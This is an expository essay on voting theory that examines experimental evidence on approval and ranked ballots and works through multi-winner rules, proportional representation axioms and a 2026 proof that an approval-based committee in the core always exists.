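*Voter Autrement*'s online experiments collected both approvals and rankings. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) uses these data to look for an ordering of the candidates along a line that fits as many voters as possible. The 2017 data include approvals from 20,076 people and rankings from 5,796, and the 2022 data include approvals from 1,379 and rankings from 412. The best orderings fitted more than 60 percent of the approval ballots but less than 4 percent of the rankings.

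An approval ballot fits a line of candidates if the approved candidates are consecutive on it. A ranking fits if the voter likes candidates less and less as she moves away from her favourite in either direction, which is a much stricter condition. With 12 candidates, 78 of the 4,095 approval ballots that name anyone fit a given line, or about one in 50. A strict ranking fits only if the last place goes to a candidate at either end of the line, the next-to-last place to a candidate at either end of what remains, and so on. This leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 of about 479 million rankings, or about one in 234,000.

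The difference between 60 and 4 percent is therefore partly due to the ballot format. Approval ballots fit the line more often because they record fewer of the comparisons on which voters might depart from it. Rankings probably also include some arbitrary choices between candidates the voter barely distinguishes.

Some French participants ranked an unapproved candidate above an approved one. Dong and colleagues found many such cases when they combined approvals with rankings and grades from several of these elections. Sincere answers based on a single preference order could not produce this pattern, however many levels of preference the voter had. The voter may have voted tactically on one of the ballots, made a mistake, or understood the two questions differently. Many other participants ranked only their favourites, so nobody can tell whether they distinguished among the rest.

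*Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) describes another experiment, in which people judged policies. Websites built for the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil presented 120 and 67 proposals, respectively, from the candidates' programmes. Participants saw a few proposals at a time, approved or rejected them, and then ranked some of those they had approved. Fewer than 2,000 people took part in France and about 750 in Brazil.

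The researchers ordered the proposals once by approvals and once by rankings, then compared the two orders using the Kendall correlation. The orders agree on a pair of proposals if both place the same one higher. The correlation is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one order reverses the other.

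| | Proposals | Pairs | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 120 | 7,140 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Brazil | 67 | 2,211 | 0.38 | 69% |

The last column assumes that no proposals tie. In France, a proposal to use 100 percent renewable energy came first by approvals but twelfth by rankings. Navarrete and colleagues suggest that many participants approved of it without considering it a priority.

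Participants ranked only proposals they had approved, so the ranking order of any two proposals leaves out everyone who rejected either one. The results therefore don't show that approval ballots get a third of comparisons wrong. Suppose 65 of 100 people approve only proposal x, five approve only y, 25 approve both but prefer y, and five approve neither. Proposal x gets 90 approvals and y gets 30, but all 25 people who rank both put y first. At least 65 people prefer x, so the approval order matches the majority preference and the ranking order does not.

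In the French experiment, participants ranked only proposals they had already approved. Some had to order the same two proposals more than once, and they gave the same order 79 percent of the time. If they had been indifferent among all the proposals they approved and had ordered them at random, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Many people therefore seem to have preferred some approved proposals to others, which is inconsistent with two-tier preferences. The figure was 89 percent in Brazil, but some participants there compared pairs of proposals without approving them first.

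These results call for caution because an indifferent person could repeat the same order out of habit, such as by putting shorter proposals first. The researchers also checked each participant's preferences among sets of three proposals for cycles. They found none in 83 percent of cases in France and 75 percent in Brazil, but tossing a coin for each comparison would also avoid a cycle 75 percent of the time. The participants were mostly male, well educated and left-leaning. People may also distinguish more finely among policies than among candidates.

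### Ballots for several seats

With several seats to fill, voters may change how many names they mark even if their opinions of the candidates stay the same. Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, tested this with 104 people recruited online. Each participant voted among five candidates worth 0, 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents to her, and was paid the value of every winner. She could see how many approvals each candidate already had. One candidate, worth nothing or 1 cent, had four approvals, and the others had three each. In some rounds, one or three more ballots were still to come.

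All 104 participants first voted in elections for one seat, then 50 voted in elections for two seats and 54 in elections for three. With one seat, 58 percent of ballots named two or three candidates. With two seats, this share rose to 71 percent. With three seats, 62 percent of ballots named exactly three candidates. The number of ballots still to come made no significant difference.

About 78 percent of the ballots were sincere, but few maximized the voter's expected payoff. Suppose a voter casts the last ballot in a one-seat election, and the leading candidate is worth nothing to them. Approving only the 25-cent candidate produces a two-way tie, worth 12.5 cents on average. Approving the top two produces a three-way tie worth 11.7 cents, and approving the top three is worth 10 cents. With three seats, the best ballot named two candidates, but most participants named three.

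| Assumption about how people vote | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| They choose the ballot with the highest expected payment | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| They approve everyone worth anything to them | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| They approve as many top candidates as there are seats | 23% | 31% | 58% |

The percentages show how often each assumption correctly predicted a ballot. With three seats, assuming that voters approve as many candidates as there are seats predicted four times as many ballots as assuming perfect tactics. A model by Scheuerman and colleagues did better still, predicting 58 to 68 percent of ballots. In this model, a voter weighs each candidate's value against the candidate's apparent chance of winning and approves everyone above a personal threshold. The model had an advantage over the simpler assumptions because the researchers fitted it to each participant's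 other ballots.

This experiment shows that people with known preferences approve more or fewer candidates depending on the number of seats. Someone who marks three names for a three-seat committee may therefore not see those three as especially better than the fourth. The experiment cannot show whether people naturally sort candidates into two tiers, because the researchers gave each participant five different values. The stakes were also small, so participants had little reason to look for the best ballot. In the one-seat example, naming two candidates instead of one cost less than a cent.

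Voters in real elections show similar habits. Scheuerman and colleagues cite work by Regenwetter, Ho and Tsetlin on professional societies that use approval voting, where many members approve only their favourite, as if casting a plurality ballot. They also cite a study by Zou, Meir and Parkes of Doodle polls, which people use to choose meeting times. The type of poll significantly affected how people responded, even though people may well have only two tiers of preference about dates.

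Public elections with approval ballots are rare. Voters in Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018, and the city used it from 2020 to elect city commissioners, two at a time. The state legislature banned the method in 2025. A voter who marks two names in such an election may find exactly two candidates acceptable, may be trying to keep a third from winning, or may be marking one name for each seat. These voters look the same in the official count. Researchers could tell them apart by surveying the same people, asking them to grade the candidates and recording which ones they had approved.

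## What approving candidates says about preferring committees

When there is one seat to fill, each possible result is a single candidate, so a voter's two tiers of candidates are also two tiers of results. When there are several seats, the results are committees. A voter may like a, b and c equally, and like everyone else less, and still care whether all three win or only one. Her approval ballot does not record this, so any rule that fills the seats depends on an assumption about how her view of candidates carries over to committees. Theorists call such an assumption a set extension.

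### Ways to value a committee

The simplest assumption is that a voter values a committee by the number of winners she approves. Another is that she wants at least one approved winner and gains nothing from a second. A third, between these two, is that her first approved winner is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. A committee with u approved winners is then worth 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/u.

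Each assumption leads to a voting rule that adds up these values over all voters and elects the committee with the highest total. The plain count elects the candidates with the most approvals. The "at least one" assumption gives the Chamberlin–Courant rule, and the shrinking weights give Proportional Approval Voting (PAV). All three belong to a family of rules that Thorvald Thiele introduced in 1895.

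In Lackner and Skowron's election for three seats, 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. The ten possible committees are of four kinds, because a, b and c are interchangeable:

| Committee | Approved winners for the 66, the 33 and the one | Plain count | At least one | Shrinking weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 3, 0, 0 | **198** | 66 | 121 |
| {a, b, d} | 2, 1, 0 | 165 | 99 | **132** |
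| {a, b, e} | 2, 0, 1 | 133 | 67 | 100 |
| {a, d, e} | 1, 1, 1 | 100 | **100** | 100 |

The PAV score is 66 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 121 for {a, b, c} and 66 × (1 + 1/2) + 33 = 132 for {a, b, d}. Each rule elects a different kind of committee from the same ballots. Assuming only that voters prefer more approved winners to fewer does not rule out any of the four kinds, because each, compared with any other, is better for some voters and worse for others.

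The committee {a, b, d} wins under any weights that make a second approved winner worth more than 1/66 of the first and a third worth less than half of the first.

The plain count is plausible when each winner gives the voter a separate benefit. If the committee divides its work into independent tasks, three capable members may well be three times as useful as one. "At least one" suits a voter who needs only one member to speak for her, or one who will use only one of the clinics whose sites her town is choosing. Shrinking weights suit cases in between, such as when a second clinic is useful on days the first is full.

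An example by Sivarajan (2016), in *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods*, shows what "at least one" can sacrifice. A thousand voters each approve two of four candidates for two seats:

| Approved pair | Voters |
|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ | 500 |
| A₁ and B₁ | 100 |
| A₁ and B₂ | 10 |
| A₂ and B₁ | 20 |
| A₂ and B₂ | 20 |
| B₁ and B₂ | 350 |

The plain count elects A₁ and A₂ and leaves 350 voters with neither of their choices. "At least one" elects A₂ and B₁, which leaves out only 10 voters but passes over A₁, the candidate with the most approvals (610). Electing A₁ and B₁ would leave out only 20 voters. PAV elects that pair, which Sivarajan also considers the best.

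Some voters may value their candidates only as a team. In *Voting for Committees in Agreeable Societies*, Davis, Orrison and Su (2014) count a voter as satisfied only if everyone on her list wins. By this standard, {a, b, c} satisfies 66 of the 100 voters in the earlier example, {a, d, e} satisfies 34 and {a, b, d} satisfies 33.

### Counting the losers too

A voter might also want the candidates she did not approve to lose. The Hamming distance between her ballot and a committee is the number of candidates she approved who lost plus the number she did not approve who won. If she approved s candidates, u of whom won, and there are k seats, the distance is s + k − 2u.

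When committee size is fixed, this distance ranks committees the same way as the plain count of approved winners. Since s and k don't depend on which committee wins, each extra approved winner lowers the distance by two. The committee with the smallest total distance therefore consists of the k candidates with the most approvals. In the 100-voter example, the totals are 136 for {a, b, c}, 202 for {a, b, d} and 332 for {a, d, e}.

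The two measures differ when the number of winners can vary. Suppose a voter approves two of ten nominees for an award. The plain count rates honouring all ten as equal to honouring just her two. Hamming distance rates it much worse, because it counts the eight she didn't approve as disagreements. Counting them that way is plausible if a blank means "no", but not if it means "no opinion".

They can also differ when a rule doesn't add up the distances. Minimax approval voting elects the committee whose largest distance from any ballot is smallest. In the 100-voter example, all ten committees tie under this rule, because each is at distance 4 from some voter. In another of Sivarajan's examples, two seats are open and 998 of 1,000 voters approve A₁ and A₂. One of the other two approves A₁ and B₂, and the last approves B₁ and B₂. Three committees tie for the smallest maximum distance, and each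 leaves out either A₁ or A₂, because electing both would give the last voter no approved candidate.

### Satisfaction or fairness?

Lackner and Skowron liken PAV's weights to the law of diminishing returns, which suggests that the weights describe how satisfied voters are. An approval ballot contains no evidence for this. In *Group Fairness in Committee Selection*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019) assume only that a voter prefers the committee with more of her approved candidates. They point out that any increasing function of that number with diminishing returns is consistent with this preference.

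How a voter values each number of approved winners would matter if she had to choose between a committee with one approved winner and a coin toss between committees with two and none. If she simply counts approved winners, she is indifferent. With PAV's weights, the sure committee is worth 1 to her and the coin toss 0.75. If she only wants at least one approved winner, the sure committee is still worth 1, but the coin toss is worth 0.5. Nobody asks voters this question, and their answers would probably differ.

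A voter might even value a second approved winner far more than the first. On a three-member committee that decides by majority, two allies control every decision, while one can always be outvoted.

The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 are easier to justify as a way of sharing seats. If a bloc of voters all approve the same candidates, and no other voter approves any of them, the bloc's uth winner adds the bloc's size divided by u to the PAV score. Suppose there are ten seats and two such blocs, of 90 and 10 voters, each with ten candidates. The larger bloc's ninth winner adds 90/9 = 10 points and its tenth would add 9, while the smaller bloc's first winner adds 10. PAV therefore gives the larger bloc nine seats and the smaller bloc one, in proportion to their sizes.

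Other functions with diminishing returns lead to different seat allocations. If satisfaction grew with the square root of the number of approved winners, the larger bloc's tenth winner would add 90 × (√10 − √9), or about 14.6, and that bloc would take all ten seats. If successive approved winners had weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the larger bloc would get eight.

It is more natural to see the weights as the designer's decision than as a measure of voters' satisfaction. They set how much a group that already has some seats counts when the next one is filled. If they were meant to measure satisfaction, it would be a remarkable coincidence for voters' feelings to follow the one pattern of the three that produces proportional shares. PAV's guarantees of proportional representation hold whether or not voters feel that way.

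### What non-experts choose

In participatory budgeting, approvals can also be extended using the cost of the approved projects. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (2025) names the number of approved projects and their total cost as the two most common measures of a voter's satisfaction. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) uses cost but acknowledges that other measures are possible. In a committee election, all candidates are treated as having the same cost, so the two measures agree.

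Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, tested such measures on people with no expertise in voting theory. They asked 80 Israeli students to imagine managing an apartment building with 50,000 shekels to spend. In each of five problems, the students saw the prices of five to seven projects and which two or three of them each resident approved. They then chose the most appropriate of five bundles, each of which was best by a different measure. One problem had five residents:

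| Projects funded | Cost (thousands) | Approved projects for each resident | Measure by which the bundle is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 35 | 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | Number of approved projects |
| 2, 3, 5 | 48 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | At least one approved project |
| 1, 2 | 49 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | Total cost of approved projects |
| 3, 4 | 49 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 2 | Square root of that cost |
| 1, 6 | 46 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Cost of the dearest approved project |

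For half the students, the bundles maximised the sum of the residents' values, as in this problem. For the other half, they maximised the product, which favours an even spread. The students did not know which measure or formula had produced each bundle.

| Measure | Share of choices, sum | Share of choices, product |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approved projects | 49% | 38.3% |
| At least one | 40.5% | 5.8% |
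| Total cost | 3.3% | 21.6% |
| Square root of total cost | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Dearest project | 2% | 15% |

The number of approved projects came first in both groups. This surprised Rosenfeld and Talmon, who had expected cost to matter. When the students later ranked descriptions of the measures, both groups put the number of projects and "at least one" well ahead of the three cost-based measures.

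The collapse of "at least one" in the second group probably does not mean that those students cared less about leaving people out. A product becomes tiny if any resident gets nothing, so with a product all five measures tend to favour bundles that give everyone something. The "at least one" bundle no longer stands out for including everyone, and the other bundles may offer more.

The second group's choices were also less consistent. In the first group, 42 percent of students chose the bundle for the same measure in at least four of the five problems, compared with 11 percent in the second. Random choices would produce about 3 percent. Another 20 students put together their own bundles. Of their answers, 46 percent matched the "number of approved projects" measure and 23 percent matched the "at least one" measure.

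The students were spending money on behalf of others, so their choices show what they thought appropriate, not how much satisfaction they would get from a second project. Rosenfeld and Talmon separated the two more clearly in another experiment, where they told 100 Israeli and Polish students exactly how much revenue each of several projects would bring to five shops. The students chose the bundle with the highest product of revenues in 37 to 41 percent of cases, and the one with the highest sum in 29 to 31 percent. A wish to spread the gains can explain a preference for the product, while diminishing satisfaction cannot easily do so, because the benefits were already given in money. The same kind of reason supports PAV's weights, since maximising a product is equivalent to maximising a sum of logarithms, which also have diminishing returns.

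This support is tentative. The difference between product and sum was not statistically significant, and when participants ranked descriptions of the aims, they ranked maximizing total revenue first. All of them were university students, and the problems were far smaller than a city's budget. None of the measures in the apartment experiment used the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3.

### When one candidate's value depends on another

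In the preferences described so far, an approved winner never makes a committee worse for the voter, though with shrinking weights or "at least one" an extra approved winner may add less value, or none. A voter's preferences are separable if her preference for a candidate does not depend on who else is elected. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) gives the example of a shopper who wants burgers whether or not the shop has buns, but wants buns only if she can also get burgers, so only her preference for burgers is separable.

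Suppose four candidates, a, b, c and d, are running for two seats, and a voter wants a or b but not both, because they would quarrel. She is happy with {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} or {b, d}, and unhappy with {a, b} or {c, d}. If she approves a and b, counting the approved members of each committee ranks {a, b} first. If she approves only a, the count ranks {a, b} above {b, c}. No approval ballot makes this count rank all four committees she is happy with above the other two.

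A ranked ballot does not solve this problem. If a has one seat, she prefers c to b for the other, but if d has one, she prefers b to c. Whichever of b and c she ranks higher, her ranking is wrong in one of these cases, and if she ranks them equally, it is wrong in both. Rules that add up scores for each candidate fail for the same reason. Some rules instead rate a committee by the voter's favourite member. For a voter with the ranking abcd, such a rule rates {a, b} and {a, c} equally.

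Another voter thinks two women, w₁ and w₂, and two men, m₁ and m₂, are equally capable, but wants one woman and one man on the committee. Her honest ranking of the candidates is a four-way tie, which looks like complete indifference. If she approves w₁ and m₁, the plain count treats {w₂, m₂} as her worst result, though she likes it as much as {w₁, m₁}. *Algebraic Voting Theory* cites work by Thomas Ratliff showing that wishes like this, such as a desire for diversity, make voters' preferences about committees more complex than their rankings of candidates.

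A wish that everyone shares can disappear in the count. Suppose four voters all want a mixed committee of two, and each approves one woman and one man:

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| First | w₁ and m₁ |
| Second | w₁ and m₂ |
| Third | w₂ and m₃ |
| Fourth | w₂ and m₄ |

Each woman has two approvals and each man has one. The plain count, "at least one" and PAV all elect the two women, a committee that none of the voters wanted.

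Similar problems arise in referendums on several questions. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) describes Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou's result that the winning combination can be every voter's last choice. For example, three voters may each want a different pair of three projects and rank passing all three last because of the cost. Each project then gets two of the three votes, so all three pass.

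These examples don't show how often such cases occur. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) cites evidence that voters' preferences on policy issues are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare. But committee members have to work together, so voters may see more connections between members than between laws.

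### Ballots that could express it

Voters could express any preference by ranking whole committees, but they would have to rank 120 committees when ten candidates run for three seats, and 15,504 when twenty run for five. They could instead name only their favourite committee and let the rule infer the rest of the ranking from each committee's Hamming distance to that favourite. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) points out that this requires little effort from voters but uses very little information about their preferences. It would serve a voter who wants a or b no better than approving two names.

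As a compromise, Nathanaël Barrot and Jérôme Lang proposed conditional approval ballots in 2016, which let a voter make her approval of one decision depend on others. *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control in Conditional Approval Voting* (Markakis and Papasotiropoulos, 2022) gives the example of a professor who supports hiring someone only if the other new colleagues have different expertise. The voter who wants a or b could approve electing b if a loses and leaving b out if a wins, and accept either outcome for everyone else. She would then disagree with one decision under {a, b} or {c, d}, and with none under the other four committees. The rule picks the result with the fewest disagreements across all voters.

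These ballots can become long. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (Amanatidis, Lampis and colleagues, 2024) mentions a voter who thinks it crucial to elect at least one member of a minority group. If the group has ten candidates, her approval of the tenth depends on which of the other nine win, and there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. She could express the same preference by approving all ten on an ordinary ballot, but only if the voting rule counts whether at least one candidate she approves wins.

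Conditional ballots are also harder to count. Amanatidis and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no method is much faster in general than checking every possible result. A computer can easily check the roughly one million possible results of twenty yes-or-no decisions, but a hundred decisions have about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. Small committees are less of a problem, since 100 candidates can form only about 75 million committees of five.

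Organisers can make the count manageable by limiting what voters may write. Amanatidis and colleagues propose ballots on which voters name groups of decisions that should all pass or all fail, which would suit someone who wants two candidates as a team. They would also allow other kinds of dependence as long as each voter's connections all involve a few key decisions. The voter who wants a or b has only one connection, so her ballot would qualify. Even when counting is faster, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their conditional preferences, which is impossible with independent yes-or-no decisions and ordinary approval ballots.

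Voters could also approve characteristics, such as a region or a profession, instead of people. *Committee Selection using Attribute Approvals* (Kagita, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2019) studies such ballots, which let a voter ask for an engineer and a northerner without naming anyone. But if a rule only adds up approved characteristics, a voter who approves both "woman" and "man" gives every candidate the same support, so her wish for balance is lost again.

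When most voters want the same kind of balance, organisers can write it into the rules, for instance by reserving seats for each region, and keep the ordinary approval ballot. Voters have nothing extra to do, but this does not help someone who objects to two particular candidates serving together.

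## The case that approval ballots suffice for committees

Approval ballots may be enough to divide committee seats fairly, even though they do not record how a voter values a team, a balanced committee or a second approved winner. The ballots define the share of seats that each group of voters deserves, given one assumption, that a voter prefers a committee with more of her approved candidates to one with fewer. A theorem from September 2026 shows that there is always a committee against which no group has a justified complaint.

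### Groups with candidates in common

If n voters fill k seats, a group of n/k voters (the Hare quota) is large enough to deserve one seat. Theorists prefer to find these groups in the ballots rather than have organisers choose them in advance, for example by party or region. Justified representation, which Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a winner.

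Sinay and Gonen (2026), in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, give an example with ten voters and five seats, so that two voters deserve one seat:

| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| First | a and c |
| Second | b and c |
| Third and fourth | d |
| The other six | e, f, g, h and i |

The plain count elects e, f, g, h and i. This violates justified representation, because the first two voters agree on c, the next two agree on d, and none of the four approves of any winner. The Chamberlin–Courant rule can elect {a, b, c, d, e}, which satisfies justified representation because every voter approves of at least one winner. But the other six voters, who make up 60 percent of the electorate and agree on five candidates, get only one of the five seats.

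For larger groups, extended justified representation requires that if at least ℓ × n/k voters approve at least ℓ candidates in common, at least one of those voters must approve ℓ or more winners. The six voters are three times the quota, so at least one of them must approve three or more winners, and since their ballots are identical, all of them do. PAV elects c, d and three of the six voters' candidates, with a score of 15. Replacing c or d with a fourth candidate approved by the six voters would lower the score to 14.5. PAV satisfies extended justified representation in every election.

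A requirement about one member of the group is stronger than it looks because it also applies to the smaller groups inside it. Without the member who has ℓ winners, the group may still be large enough to deserve ℓ − 1, and then one of the remaining voters must have at least that many.

A looser version, proportional justified representation, counts every winner whom anybody in the group approves. Suppose four voters fill four seats. They all approve a, b, c and d, and each also approves one candidate whom nobody else approves. A committee of the four candidates with one approval each passes the looser test, because the voters together approve all four winners. It fails the extended test, because each voter approves only one winner, while {a, b, c, d} would have given each of them four.

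### The core

Both tests protect a group only as far as its members agree on the same candidates. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, give an example in which this is not enough. Four voters fill eight seats, so each voter deserves two:

| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| First | a, b and c |
| Second | a, b and d |
| Third and fourth | e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄, e₅ and e₆ |

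PAV can elect a, b and all six of the third and fourth voters' candidates. The first two voters then have two approved winners each, and the other two have six each. Extended justified representation allows this because the first two voters agree only on a and b, who both won. But these two voters are half the electorate, and with half the seats they could elect a, b, c and d, which would give each of them three approved winners.

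A committee is in the core if there is no group of voters S and set of candidates T such that S is large enough to deserve |T| seats and every voter in S approves more candidates in T than in the committee. Munagala, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe this as fair taxation in *Approximate Core for Committee Selection via Multilinear Extension and Market Clearing*. If every voter pays an equal share of the committee's cost, no group could have spent its own money in a way that all its members would prefer.

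Any committee in the core also passes the earlier tests. Lackner and Skowron show that if the members of a group deserving ℓ seats approved ℓ candidates in common, but each approved fewer than ℓ of the winners, the group could object by proposing those ℓ candidates.

The quota matters in an election where 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. With three seats, the Hare quota is 33⅓, so the 33 voters who approve d fall just short of deserving a seat. The voter who approves e could join them, but no single candidate is approved by all 34. The committee {a, b, c} is therefore in the core.

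The Droop quota is n/(k+1), which is 25 here, so a group deserves |T| seats if it has more than |T| × 25 members. The 33 voters can now object to {a, b, c} by proposing d.

| Committee | Hare quota (33⅓) | Droop quota (25) |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | In the core | The 33 object with {d} |
| {a, b, d} | In the core | In the core |
| {a, b, e} | In the core | The 33 object with {d} |
| {a, d, e} | In the core | The 66 object with {a, b} |

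Because a, b and c are interchangeable, the table covers all ten possible committees. With the Hare quota, the core excludes none of them, not even {a, d, e}, because 66 voters are two-thirds of a voter short of deserving two seats. With the Droop quota, only {a, b, d} and its two equivalents remain, which are also the committees PAV elects. Approval ballots are enough to apply either standard once someone has chosen the quota.

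### A committee in the core always exists

Becker and colleagues proved that the core is never empty. For any approval ballots and any number of seats k smaller than the number of candidates, there is a committee of k members for which no group S and set T meet both of these conditions:

- |S| ≥ |T| × n/k.
- Every voter in S approves more candidates in T than in the committee.

The result also holds for every quota between n/k and n/(k+1). At the Droop quota itself, it holds if the group must have strictly more than |T| × n/(k+1) members. When two voters approve different candidates for a single seat, the Droop quota is 1. If one voter were enough to object, each would object to the other's candidate, so the inequality must be strict.

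The proof works by attaching payments to a committee. Each voter has a budget of 1, which she divides between the winners she approves and a reserve. With q as the quota, the payments must meet four conditions:

- A voter's payments and her reserve add up to 1.
- Her reserve is at least as large as any payment she makes.
- For each losing candidate, the reserves of all the voters who approve that candidate add up to less than q.
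- Each winner receives at most q in total.

If such payments exist, the committee is in the core. Suppose a group S wants to replace the committee with T, and every member approves more candidates in T than in the committee. Charge each member her current payment for every approved winner who is also in T, and her reserve for every approved newcomer. For each approved winner she loses, she gains a newcomer, whose charge is at least as high as her old payment for that winner. She also gains at least one additional newcomer, for whom she is charged her reserve. Her total charge is therefore at least her old payments plus her reserve, which sum to 1, so the whole group pays at least |S|.

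We can also add up the same money by candidate. A winner who stays receives at most q, and a newcomer receives less than q, because his supporters' reserves total less than q. T includes at least one newcomer, so its candidates together receive less than q × |T|. Hence |S| < q × |T|, and the group is too small to deserve T.

In the example with four voters and eight seats, the quota is 1/2. The committee of a, b, c, d and e₁ to e₄ has this certificate:

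| Voter | Reserve | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/4 each to a, b and c |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 each to a, b and d |
| Third | 1/5 | 1/5 each to e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ |
| Fourth | 1/5 | 1/5 each to e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ |

Candidates a and b each receive exactly 1/2, and the other winners receive less. The losers are e₅ and e₆, whose two supporters have 2/5 left over.

PAV can elect the committee made up of a, b and all six of the others, but this committee has no certificate. The first two voters have a total budget of 2 and can pay a and b at most 1/2 each, so they have at least 1 left between them. One of them therefore has at least 1/2 left, which gives c or d enough support to violate the third condition.

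A committee may also be in the core with uneven payments. If a, b, c and five of the third and fourth voters' candidates win, the first voter can pay 1/5 each to a and b and 3/10 to c, while the second pays 3/10 each to a and b. The second voter pays more for a and b because she has no third winner to pay for.

Certificates also make committees easier to check. Deciding whether a given committee is in the core is computationally hard in general, but linear programming can quickly find a certificate if one exists. Some committees in the core have no certificate, because a certificate exists only if the committee also withstands objections in which voters take part fractionally and propose fractions of candidates. Becker and colleagues call this stronger property core+ and proved that a committee with this property always exists.

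### The harmonic entropy rule

PAV comes close to providing such a certificate. Suppose each voter with u approved winners splits her budget equally among those winners and her reserve, so that each part is 1/(u + 1). Adding a losing candidate to the committee would raise the PAV score by 1/(u + 1) for each of his supporters, which adds up to their total reserve. Some member of the enlarged committee could then be removed with a loss of at most n/(k+1), because the losses from removing each of the k + 1 members separately add up to at most 1 per voter. If the supporters' reserves came to q or more, this swap would raise the score, so the original committee would not have been the best one. A PAV committee therefore always meets the first three conditions. Only the limit on payments to winners can fail, as it does when the first two voters each pay 1/3 to a and 1/3 to b, so that each candidate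 receives 2/3.

The harmonic entropy rule of Becker and colleagues is based on this argument but builds in the limit. It picks the committee and set of payments that together have the highest total score, subject to every condition except the one about losing candidates. A voter contributes her PAV score if she divides her budget evenly, and less the more unevenly she divides it.

The score for an uneven division of the budget comes from repeatedly adding a new part. Each time, the largest parts shrink to a common size, and what they lose forms a new part of that size. After enough steps, all the parts are equal. The voter's score is the PAV score of this final division minus the size of the largest part before each step.

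Suppose a voter approves one winner, pays 1/4 of her budget and keeps 3/4. The first step produces parts of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The second produces four parts of 1/4, which correspond to three approved winners and a score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. Her score is 11/6 − 3/4 − 3/8 = 17/24, or about 0.71. An even division would have scored 1, and keeping the whole budget would have scored 0.

Under this definition, adding an approved candidate to the committee still raises a voter's score by the size of her reserve. If the supporters of a losing candidate held q or more in reserve, adding him would raise the total by at least q, even after scaling back the payments to respect the limit. Removing some member would again lower the total by at most n/(k+1). Since q is larger than n/(k+1), the swap would raise the total, so the best committee must also meet the condition about losing candidates.

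In the example, PAV scores the committee with a, b and six others at 7.90 and the evenly divided one at 7.83. The harmonic entropy rule reverses this ranking because the limit prevents the first two voters from giving a and b more than 1/4 each on average. This lowers the first committee's score to 7.57, so the evenly divided committee wins with an unchanged score of 7.83.

Finding the best committee under this rule is computationally hard, but a committee does not have to be the best to be in the core. A computer can start with any committee and swap one member at a time, making only swaps that raise the score by at least a fixed amount. When no such swap remains, the committee has a certificate that it is in the core. With the Hare quota, the number of swaps is at most 2k(k + 1)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k), so ten seats need at most 644, however many people vote. Each comparison takes polynomial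 time, so the total work grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of voters, candidates and seats. The same search also finds a committee in the core for the Droop quota.

GPT-6 Astra, an AI model, found the rule and the proof in a long session with the three researchers. The theorem for the Hare quota has a formal proof in Lean, a proof checker. Earlier results covered only special cases. Dominik Peters had proved that the core is never empty with up to eight seats, and *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) had proved the same for elections with at most seven different ballots.

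### When voters have richer preferences

The guarantee does not extend to ballots that record more. Cheng and colleagues describe six voters who fill three seats and care about two separate groups of candidates:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | a, b, c, then the others |
| Second | b, c, a, then the others |
| Third | c, a, b, then the others |
| Fourth | d, e, f, then the others |
| Fifth | e, f, d, then the others |
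| Sixth | f, d, e, then the others |

Each half of the electorate forms a majority cycle. With three seats, either a, b and c or d, e and f get at most one seat. Suppose a is the only winner among a, b and c. The second and third voters both prefer c to a, and two voters deserve one seat, so they can object and propose c. If b or c had won instead, two voters would likewise prefer another candidate, and if none of the three had won, it would be even easier to object. Every committee therefore faces an objection.

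Cheng and colleagues assume that voters judge a committee by its best member. *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2021) also considers voters who look first at whether their favourite wins, then at their second choice, and so on. The same objections work for these voters.

Numerical values do not help either. Suppose each voter values her first choice at 2, her second at 1 and everyone else at 0, and values a committee at the sum for its members. If only a wins from the first group, the second voter gets 0 and the third gets 1. Electing c would give them 1 and 2. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020) uses this pattern to show that the core can be empty with additive utilities even when all candidates cost the same.

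If each of the six voters instead approves her top two candidates, the committee {a, d, e} is in the core. Only the second voter, who approves b and c, has no approved winner, and one voter is too few to claim a seat. The third voter approves a and c, so she would gain nothing from replacing a with c and has no reason to join the objection.

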